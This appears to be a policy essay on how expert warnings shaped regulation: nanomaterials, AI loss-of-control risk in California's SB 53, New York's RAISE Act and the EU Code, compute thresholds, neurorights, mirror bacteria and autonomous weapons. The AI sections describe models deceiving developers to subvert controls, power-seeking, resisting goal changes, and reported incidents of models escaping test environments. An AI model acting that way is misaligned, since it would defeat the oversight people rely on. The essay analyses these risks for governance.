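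The EPA called the programme a success, but estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Many submissions contained no data on hazards or exposure. The Environmental Defense Fund added in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* that companies had claimed confidentiality for much of what they submitted. It later put the number of nanomaterials on the market at more than 1,800, which would mean companies had reported about 7%. The figures suggest that companies had little reason to volunteer data that might lead to restrictions.

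The EPA did not require reports on existing nanomaterials until 2017. The European Union had started to regulate them earlier and went further.

| Rule | What companies must do |
|---|---|
| EU cosmetics regulation, adopted 2009 and applied from 2013 | Mark nanomaterials as "nano" in the ingredients list and, for most of them, notify the European Commission six months before sale |
| EPA reporting rule, 2017 | Report existing information once, including production, exposure and known hazards, with no duty to carry out new tests |
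| EU chemicals regulation (REACH), revised annexes applied from 2020 | Describe the size, shape and surface of nanoscale forms when registering a substance, and provide safety data for them |

These rules all use the range of 1 to 100 nanometres, but they do not cover the same materials. The European Commission's general definition, first published in 2011 and revised in 2022, normally covers a material if at least half its particles, by number, fall within the range. The American rule exempts a material if those particles make up less than 1% of its weight.

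Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of round particles 50 and 500 nanometres across. Half the particles are small enough, so the powder is a nanomaterial in Europe. But each large particle weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one, so the small particles make up only about 0.1% of the powder's weight, and the American rule exempts it.

The toxicologists therefore got lawmakers to address their concerns and adopt part of their remedy. The labelling rule resembles one of the Royal Society's recommendations, and the revised REACH annexes came close to another, but only 16 years later. The European Parliament and consumer groups had also pressed for nanomaterial rules, but without toxicologists they would have had little evidence of a risk. In the United States, the EPA would probably have reviewed carbon nanotubes even without the toxicologists, because its existing procedure for new chemicals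 covered them.

European rules are still changing. Since February 2025, the EU has barred new cosmetics containing nanoscale gold, platinum or copper from its market. In July 2025, however, as part of a plan to reduce paperwork, the Commission proposed dropping the separate advance notification for cosmetics with nanomaterials.

### Why governments regulated particles

The toxicologists' account fit existing laws. Officials could add particle size to a chemical registration or a word to a cosmetics label. No agency was responsible for machines that copied themselves, so Drexler's supporters would have needed a new law, and probably a new regulator, for a technology that did not exist.

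Particles were also on sale and in factories. Researchers could expose animals to them, compare doses and measure the air that workers breathed, even if their instruments were still crude. Regulators could use such evidence to require respirators, but Drexler's calculations gave them nothing to inspect. The scientists at Asilomar had also addressed laboratory accidents and left out more distant uses, but they had chosen that focus themselves.

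Funders and companies had a further reason to prefer the toxicologists, whose research could reassure customers and insurers. That research also concerned particular products, so a bad result for one material did not discredit the whole field. A warning about grey goo, however, threatened the reputation of everything called nanotechnology. The broad official definition made this worse by putting stain-resistant trousers and Drexler's assemblers under one name.

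### Did Drexler lose because the fear was wrong?

Another explanation is that governments ignored the danger of runaway machines because it was not real. Drexler later gave this view some support. According to The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs*, he and Chris Phoenix published a paper in June 2004 arguing that nobody needs to build anything like a runaway replicator, because molecular manufacturing would work better without one. Drexler had already told Smalley that his proposed factories would contain no roaming, self-copying robots.

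However, that paper appeared six months after Congress had replaced the study and several years after Roco and his colleagues had built a programme around other research, so it cannot have caused either decision. Drexler had also given up only part of the original warning. He still thought that molecular manufacturing was possible and that people might deliberately abuse it, and he told Smalley that failing to develop it would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The study would have examined whether the technology was feasible, which also mattered for the danger of deliberate abuse.

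More than twenty years later, nobody has built the kind of factory Drexler described, so governments have so far lost little by leaving it out of their rules. Doubting Drexler was reasonable in 2003, but Congress could have tested those doubts for about $5 million, less than 0.15% of what it authorised for nanotechnology in the same Act.

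## How AI extinction risk was rewritten in legal definitions

No regulator ever had to deal with Drexler's runaway machines, but laws in California and New York and the European Union's Code of Practice now address a comparable fear, that an AI system might escape its makers' control. AI safety researchers had warned of human extinction, but the two American laws deal with a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. These laws apply only to models that took an enormous amount of computing to train.

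### A one-sentence warning and the argument behind it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories.

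The statement was deliberately short. The organisers hoped to open up discussion, explaining in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. The statement identifies a problem and ranks it but gives no cause or remedy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told journalists that there were many pathways to disaster, including the use of AI to make biological weapons deadlier than natural pandemics, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*.

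Longer works supply the cause. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the argument about loss of control into steps:

- People will be able to build AI systems that make plans and carry them out in the world with great skill, and will have strong incentives to do so.
- It will be much harder to build such systems with safe goals than to build ones that only look safe enough to use.
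- Some of the unsafe systems will seek power, because money, computing and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal.
- Some of these attempts will succeed on such a scale that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Carlsmith multiplied rough probabilities for the steps in the argument and put the risk at about 5% by 2070, later raising the estimate to more than 10%. Anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to hold such systems back until somebody can show that their goals are safe. Some researchers go further and want governments to ban or slow the development of these systems.

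### What the laws define

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to harm above the stated size. The harm must come from one incident in which the model does one of three things, according to AGORA's copy of the law:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
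- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York now uses the same definition as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used the term "critical harm", set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and listed weapons and autonomous crimes but not the evasion of control. It also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as a narrower standard than California's. The amended law replaced "critical harm" with California's term, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*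 (2026) explains. The amendments removed New York's ban on releasing dangerous models, but they also brought its definition closer to the researchers' account.

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", and the harm must be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and it is so broad that a company could hardly test for it. The Code of Practice makes it usable by listing the four risks that every signatory must assess.

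| Part of the researchers' account | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Not mentioned; falls under "more than 50" deaths | Not mentioned; falls under harm to society |
| Loss of control | Listed as "evading the control" of a developer or user | One of the four risks |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Listed | Two of the four risks |
| Goals that differ from human ones | Absent | Listed as a source of loss of control |
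| Limits on building such systems | None | Signatories may not proceed while they find a risk unacceptable |
| Added by legislators or drafters | Theft, extortion and property damage | Harmful manipulation, fundamental rights and market effects |

### How loss of control survived

California's legislators named loss of control over AI in their findings for SB 53, along with hacking and biological attacks. The law also requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight while the company is using it internally. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. New York adopted the same wording, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces. The idea that a dangerous model might hide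 what it is doing comes from AI safety research.

These clauses are also the best evidence that the researchers made a difference. Legislators worried about terrorism or crime would probably have thought of weapons and cyberattacks on their own, but they would have been much less likely to write a rule about software deceiving its developer.

But the reporting duty is narrower than the concern behind it. If a model broke out of an isolated test environment, copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody, many AI safety researchers would regard this as the kind of early warning they most want governments to hear about. Under SB 53, loss of control and the theft of a model's weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. The company would have to report the escape only if the model had also deceived it in the way described above, outside a test designed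 to provoke such deception.

The example is now realistic. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's office referred in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. SB 53 did not require the companies to report those incidents unless someone was injured or a model deceived its developer.

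### What disappeared

The American definition covers events that kill more than 50 people, so it includes extinction without mentioning it. A developer has the same duties whether its model might kill 51 people or eight billion. The definition therefore leaves out the researchers' main reason for treating AI as a global priority, which is that nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards. A legislature could still change the law after an accident that killed 51 people.

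The requirement of a single incident also excludes gradual loss of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any dramatic event, as companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI until human wishes no longer matter much. SB 53 separately excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which includes most American military uses.

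The American laws also omit the cause of the risk. SB 53 mentions a model's "objectives" in its definition of an AI model, but not in its definition of catastrophic risk. A company can therefore comply by testing what its model can do, without investigating what goals the model tends to pursue. In Carlsmith's argument, the danger comes from the combination of capabilities and goals.

European rules kept the concern that humans could lose control of AI. A recital to the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, refers to problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists misalignment, deception, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed among the possible sources of loss of control. This is probably partly because Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, was one of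 the experts who led the drafting of the Code, whereas California's legislators had to get their text past an industry lobby and a governor who had already vetoed one bill.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law does not require this.

### Counting operations

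Regulators cannot tell from a definition of harm which models to watch, so researchers proposed counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models had become more capable as developers used more computing power to train them, so the largest training runs seemed most likely to produce new dangers. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed using training computation to decide which models to regulate. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU Code.

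Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the advantages of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, the count is simple, and outsiders can check it to some extent. But Heim and Koessler recommended thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserved a closer look. Tests of those models' capabilities would then determine the safeguards.

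President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which no known model had reached at the time. The EU chose 10²⁵, close to the biggest models of 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶. New York's bill originally had a second test, that the computing must have cost more than $100 million, but the final law follows California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

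The EU and the American states use their thresholds differently. In the EU, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that it is not especially capable, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities or number of users. This approach is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind. In California, the number of training operations is the only technical test, and no official can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

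American legislators also dropped a more ambitious way of using computing power to regulate AI. Many researchers want governments to monitor the data centres where training happens, since a large cluster of chips is hard to hide. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have placed duties on companies that provide computing power as well as on developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

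### A worked estimate

Outsiders usually estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so only those count.

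Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

This is almost ten times the EU's threshold but 4% below the American one. The European Commission would presume that the model poses systemic risks, while California and New York would not count it as a frontier model.

The formula leaves out later stages of training that SB 53 counts, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Another 4 × 10²⁴ operations would bring the example up to the threshold, so whether the law applies could depend on how a company counts a relatively small final stage. The EU also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 does not mention it, so companies and regulators could disagree about whether it counts when a large model produces training data for a smaller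 one.

Sara Hooker objected to the whole approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Better data and methods keep letting small models overtake larger, older ones, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of danger over time. For example, DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That was below even the European threshold, yet V3 rivalled the leading American models at the time.

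### Who is still covered

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, provided stronger evidence for Hooker's objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, and many of the models used considerably less.

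SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. That makes it a "frontier developer", and annual revenue above $500 million makes it a "large" one. Kaplan's "most" implies that some models did cross the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that these include Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models.

The main duties under SB 53, however, apply model by model. A developer's framework, release reports and incident reports have to cover only models above the threshold. For other models, the law only encourages developers to report incidents. Most of the Claude models of 2026 therefore fall outside these duties, even though Anthropic itself is covered. Anthropic voluntarily publishes safety reports on many of them.

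This gap came from a change in the bill. The earlier draft defined catastrophic risk in terms of a large developer's "foundation model", a category with no minimum amount of computing, so a large developer would have had to consider catastrophic risks from its smaller models too. By September 2025 the definition referred only to a "frontier model", according to a later California Assembly analysis (2025).

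New York uses the same threshold for models, so the result there should be similar. A model that used slightly under 10²⁶ operations is still well above the EU's threshold. To avoid the EU's presumption, a developer would have to use less than a tenth of the American figure.

A developer that never crosses 10²⁶ training operations has no duties under SB 53, however rich it is or however capable its models are. The commenter on backslashN's post suggests that highly capable models may soon fall below this threshold. If Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and training methods have since become three times as efficient, a company could now train an equally capable model with about 10²⁶, though both figures are guesses. backslashN concludes from Kaplan's announcement that this trend could also undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller,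 unmonitored ones may soon be enough.

### Finding a better measure

California's legislators expected their definition to become outdated, so they told the state's technology department to recommend any updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027. They acknowledged in the law's findings that less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the instructions to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

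Those criteria favour computing because each alternative, though a better measure of capability, fails at least one of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. Developers can forecast it, but they calculate it on different collections of text, so outsiders cannot easily compare the results. It also excludes whatever a model learns later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

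Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety problems. Anthropic would combine tests of what a finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI already does. These tests measure what the researchers fear much more directly. But nobody can run them before training, and the company being tested has an interest in the results, so they would need independent evaluators with access to its internal work.

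A regulator could use both approaches, using a low computing threshold to decide who must run the tests and the test results to decide which safeguards are required. Lowering California's threshold to the European level would cover most of the models Kaplan described. It would also cover more companies, but the revenue threshold would still exempt small ones from the heaviest duties.

### Enforceable, or emptied of its substance?

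The case for the definitions is that a government can check whether a company has assessed three listed dangers, published the results and followed its own plan, whereas it cannot enforce a duty to prevent extinction. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's clear scope and its focus on demonstrated risks. That praise is only partly deserved, because no AI model had killed anyone by evading control when the law passed, so one of the three dangers was still hypothetical. The law's numerical thresholds, such as 50 deaths, are also less precise than they look, because a company has to judge in advance whether the risk of such an event is "material", and the law gives no probability.

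A better defence is that legislators needed evidence before they could go further. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, 2026) argues that SB 53 will produce this evidence by making companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert panel whose advice formed the basis of the law, and has since joined Anthropic. The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on companies having to report the events that matter. The paper itself says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The most obvious omission from the reporting requirements is an AI escape that injures nobody.

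The opposite view is that the researchers' words entered the law without their argument. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. The American laws mention loss of control but leave out why it might happen, why it could be irreversible, and what the researchers wanted done about it. A developer could comply fully with these laws and still build the kind of system that Carlsmith describes.

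This criticism is largely right about the American laws. It is less fair to the European Code, which kept both the cause and a conditional duty to stop, so putting the idea into legal language did not require these losses. The need for enforceable rules explains the list of dangers and perhaps the death toll, but not why California dropped the question about shutting a model down, which any company could answer with a yes or no.

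California may restore some of what it left out. In November 2026 a state agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended that the state set mandatory safety standards and have the power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. It also proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would directly limit building the systems the researchers fear, and no American state has one. The recommendations need legislation, which would have to define recursive self-improvement before anyone could enforce a cap on it.

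## Warnings before a technology exists: brain data, mirror bacteria and autonomous weapons

California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would limit something that AI developers are still working towards. Three other groups of experts have asked for rules before harm occurred. Neuroscientists and ethicists wanted brain data protected, biologists wanted nobody to create mirror bacteria, and a few academics wanted a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The first binding rule on brain data came within four years, while the campaign against autonomous weapons still has no treaty after 17.

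Experts who warn about a technology before it exists face the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe for AI, because they have little proof of harm. But they should also meet less opposition, since companies and governments do not yet depend on the technology.

### From a workshop to Chile's constitution

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, became worried after his laboratory learned to decode activity in the visual cortex of mice and alter it with lasers. In May 2017, neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and AI engineers met at Columbia to discuss where such work might lead. That November, Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and about two dozen colleagues published a warning in *Nature* titled *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017).

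Brain implants already let paralysed people move a cursor or steer a wheelchair, and scans could show roughly whether someone was thinking of a person or a car. The group thought it might take decades for such devices to become part of daily life, but expected companies and governments to be able to read and manipulate mental processes eventually. It made several requests:

- companies should share people's neural data only with their explicit consent, and governments should regulate its sale as strictly as the sale of human organs;
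- human rights treaties should protect people's mental integrity and their ability to choose their own actions, protections the group called "neurorights";
- a new international convention should define prohibited uses, and a UN working group should check whether countries comply;
- governments should limit devices that enhance mental abilities, and strictly regulate military uses.

Yuste took the idea to Chile in 2019, when he spoke at a public event on future technologies coordinated by a Senate committee. Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2024) recount in *Neurorights in the Constitution* that he warned politicians there that it was now possible to read emotions and thoughts directly from the brain. He then worked on a proposal for new rights with legislators and Chilean academics, including Ruiz, Valera and their colleagues. Some participants objected that the constitution already protected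 privacy, but the legislators carried on. According to the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, the Senate committee unanimously approved a constitutional amendment in December 2020. It took effect in October 2021 and requires special protection for brain activity and "the information derived from it".

Chile's political situation helped Yuste's proposal. Mass protests in October 2019 led the country's parties to agree to a referendum on a new constitution, and Ruiz and colleagues suggest that some politicians saw a chance to write every possible right into it. Yuste's idea was already circulating by then. Without him, Chile would very probably not have added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021.

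The amendment soon reached the courts. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to start it, sued the American company Emotiv over data from a headset he had used. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the company had violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy, and ordered it to delete the data. It also told the health and customs agencies to make sure the headset complied with Chilean law. But in 2024 the health agency concluded that, because Emotiv sold the headset for research and personal use, it was not a medical device and fell outside the agency's normal powers. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that this left no obvious regulator for the scores and profiles such headsets produce.

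A separate bill would fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to register any neurotechnology and making everyone from the producer to the operator liable for harm from commercial uses. The Chamber of Deputies was still discussing the bill in April 2026, four and a half years after the amendment.

### Do new rights duplicate old ones?

Many legal scholars think the effort to establish neurorights was unnecessary. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) calls for an end to lobbying for neurorights and for developing existing rights instead, arguing that neurorights promote "rights inflationism" and treat the brain as more special than it is. The paper *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* describes this view as the dominant one in the literature, though it argues against it.

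Critics in Chile say the Emotiv case supports them. The law professors Danielle Zaror Miralles and Pablo Contreras argue that data protection law already required the deletion, Spichak (2025) reports in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, argues that asking for a new right implies that existing rights do not cover the case, which gives companies an excuse until the new right exists.

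Yuste replies that existing rights and privacy laws do not protect brain data adequately. His foundation examined seven human rights treaties and found gaps in this protection in all of them. It also read the user agreements of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers, and found that 29 gave the company rights that would let it sell the data. Yuste has suggested that some critics may have industry funding, though the critics Spichak interviewed said they had no funding from neurotechnology companies.

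*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, gave a more careful answer some months before the *Nature* article. They proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They tested these against criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston, under which a new right should protect something fundamental, add to existing law rather than repeat it, be able to win wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create definite duties. They thought all four rights passed. Ienca has since told Spichak that he has no fixed view on whether to add rights or reinterpret old ones.

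The main weakness of neurorights is their imprecision. Ruiz and colleagues criticize Chilean legislators for not clearly distinguishing neural data from mental data, or devices that record the brain from devices that change it. The survey of user agreements is good evidence that consumers lack protection, but an ordinary privacy law could forbid such agreements without creating a new human right. Chile's main legal gain is separate constitutional protection for information derived from brain activity, though courts have not yet shown how much this adds.

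### What American states protected

In the United States the Neurorights Foundation took the simpler route of amending privacy laws. It worked with the Colorado Medical Society on a bill that the governor signed in April 2024, and California, Montana and Connecticut followed. Collins (2026), in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, a briefing note for the foundation, reports that only two legislators in Colorado, California and Montana combined voted against the bills. The note and Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* both describe how each state defined neural data differently.

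| State | Measurements covered | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Sensitive only if used, or meant to be used, for identification |
| California, 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana, 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes physical effects such as breathing rate and movement |
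| Connecticut, 2025 | Brain and spinal cord only | Excludes nerves elsewhere in the body |

These details determine which products the laws cover. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's bill, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that a wristband might one day collect the data that headsets collect now. A wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm would fall under California's definition but not Connecticut's. In Colorado, a headset company that measured customers' moods without trying to identify anyone could argue that its data were not sensitive.

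Yuste's group had also wanted neural data to be shared only if the person agreed. Connecticut requires consent, but California lets companies sell neural data unless the consumer objects.

The largest omission is what companies can infer without measuring nerves. The *Nature* article had mentioned that typing patterns could reveal early Parkinson's disease, and had warned that companies could draw conclusions about people who never shared their brain data. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that laws on neural data alone therefore cannot protect mental privacy. Yet the foundation now advises states to leave such inferences out, narrowing the experts' own proposal to what legislators would accept. The foundation explains in its note that all four states considered covering inferences and refused, partly because companies were ready to defend their use of each kind of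 data. It also claims that inferred data are much less sensitive, which is hard to accept when typing patterns can help diagnose a brain disease.

The laws might still have passed without the foundation, only later, because states were already adding categories to their lists of sensitive data. Connecticut acted without the foundation's help, but it did so to match California, where the foundation had been active.

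Vermont's law of May 2026 names most of what the neuroscientists feared but does not yet provide a remedy, whereas California's law provides a usable remedy for a small part of it. *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) recognises six broad rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised changes to personality, but an advisory council has until January 2027 to propose the definitions and protections. The legislature's record, *H.814 (Act 101)* (2026), lists two of the foundation's staff among the witnesses.

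Internationally, the group has obtained advice to governments. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025, the first global text of its kind, according to *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy* (Debnath, 2026). UNESCO recommendations are not binding. *Could your brain data be used against you?* (Global Issues, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the UN Secretary-General that called for a ban on coercive uses and warned that courts might one day accept data from a gaming headset as evidence. The convention proposed in the *Nature* article still does not exist nine years later.

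### Biologists who gave up their own project

Proteins, DNA and many other molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research institute RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years.

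In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria, and natural predators might not keep them in check, so they could spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, as well as Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

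The biologists asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and funders not to pay for attempts. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because some could make useful drugs. Unlike the signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, who asked for a pause in work they intended to resume, these biologists were prepared to give up on creating mirror bacteria altogether.

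Scientists, funders and policy specialists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and the organisers planned another meeting in Singapore for 2026. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. By 2025 John Glass, one of the signatories, could say that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research.

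No country appears to have passed a law specifically against mirror bacteria. RAND wrote its guide in November 2026 for policymakers who might be new to the idea, so most governments are probably still at an early stage. The harder disagreement among scientists is over which steps toward mirror bacteria to restrict. A mirror protein is harmless in itself and may be medically valuable, but techniques for making larger mirror molecules could also make it easier to build a mirror cell.

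The biologists' warning is easier to believe because some of them gave up a research goal by making it. But it still rests on theory and on experiments with separate molecules. As at Asilomar, the biologists want to prevent the experiment that would settle the matter.

For now, a norm among scientists may be enough, because few laboratories could make progress towards a mirror cell. The norm will be less reliable once the work becomes easier, because future researchers may not feel bound by a warning that 38 people published in 2024.

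### Seventeen years without a treaty

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control began in 2009 with four academics: the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They wanted states to ban weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They doubted that machines could reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, and thought it would be unclear whom to blame for a machine's mistakes.

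The committee helped get autonomous weapons onto the international agenda quickly. It joined Human Rights Watch and other organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, and more than 270 scientists and engineers signed the committee's call for a ban that year. In May 2014 governments held their first talks on the subject in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The US Defense Department had already adopted a policy in 2012 requiring that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but that policy binds only American forces, and the department can rewrite it.

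Twelve years of talks led to a review conference in November 2026. The convention has 128 member states, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the proposal shrank over the last two days:

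- By Thursday evening, delegates had put "consider and formulate" forward as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- During the night, supporters of a treaty offered an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.
- At about two in the morning, the text still promised to negotiate, and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
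- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions had gone.

Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames Russia for the final refusal and both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names both countries. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that a group of government experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding.

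Meanwhile, the weapons are no longer hypothetical. Campaigners at the conference said armies were already using AI to help choose targets, and Fujimoto and Benz describe commercial systems that assign tasks to drones automatically. The roboticists warned early, but the delay since then has given armies and their suppliers more to lose from a ban.

Supporters could still write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without them too.

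### Who stood to lose

| | Brain data | Mirror bacteria | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | About 25 people | 38 people | 4 people |
| Warning | 2017 | 2024 | 2009 |
| Main request | Consent, new human rights and a convention | Nobody should create them | An international ban |
| Result by late 2026 | Chile's amendment, American state laws and UNESCO's advice | Wide agreement among scientists | UN talks, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty |
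| Time to first binding rule | Just under four years | Apparently none after two years | No international rule after 17 years |
| Main losers from regulation | A few young companies | Scientists with plans to build them | Major armies |

The three cases differed much more in their opponents than in the size of the expert group, which does not explain the results. The committee on robot weapons started with four people but soon had a worldwide campaign and most governments on its side, and it still failed to get a treaty. In 2017 Yuste and Goering put the neurotechnology industry's spending at only $100 million a year, so legislators could protect brain data without upsetting a powerful industry. The biologists who wanted to build mirror cells were among those asking for restraint. Regulating autonomous weapons would constrain the armed forces of countries that could veto the rule.

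Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from within the neurorights case. The same experts won near-unanimous votes to protect data from brain sensors, but the same legislatures gave them no protection for inferences drawn from ordinary devices, and those inferences matter to far more companies. Their request to restrict military uses has not produced a treaty either.

An earlier example is from 1995, when the members of the same Geneva convention agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army relied on them. The consensus rule did not prevent this ban, and armies had little to lose from it.

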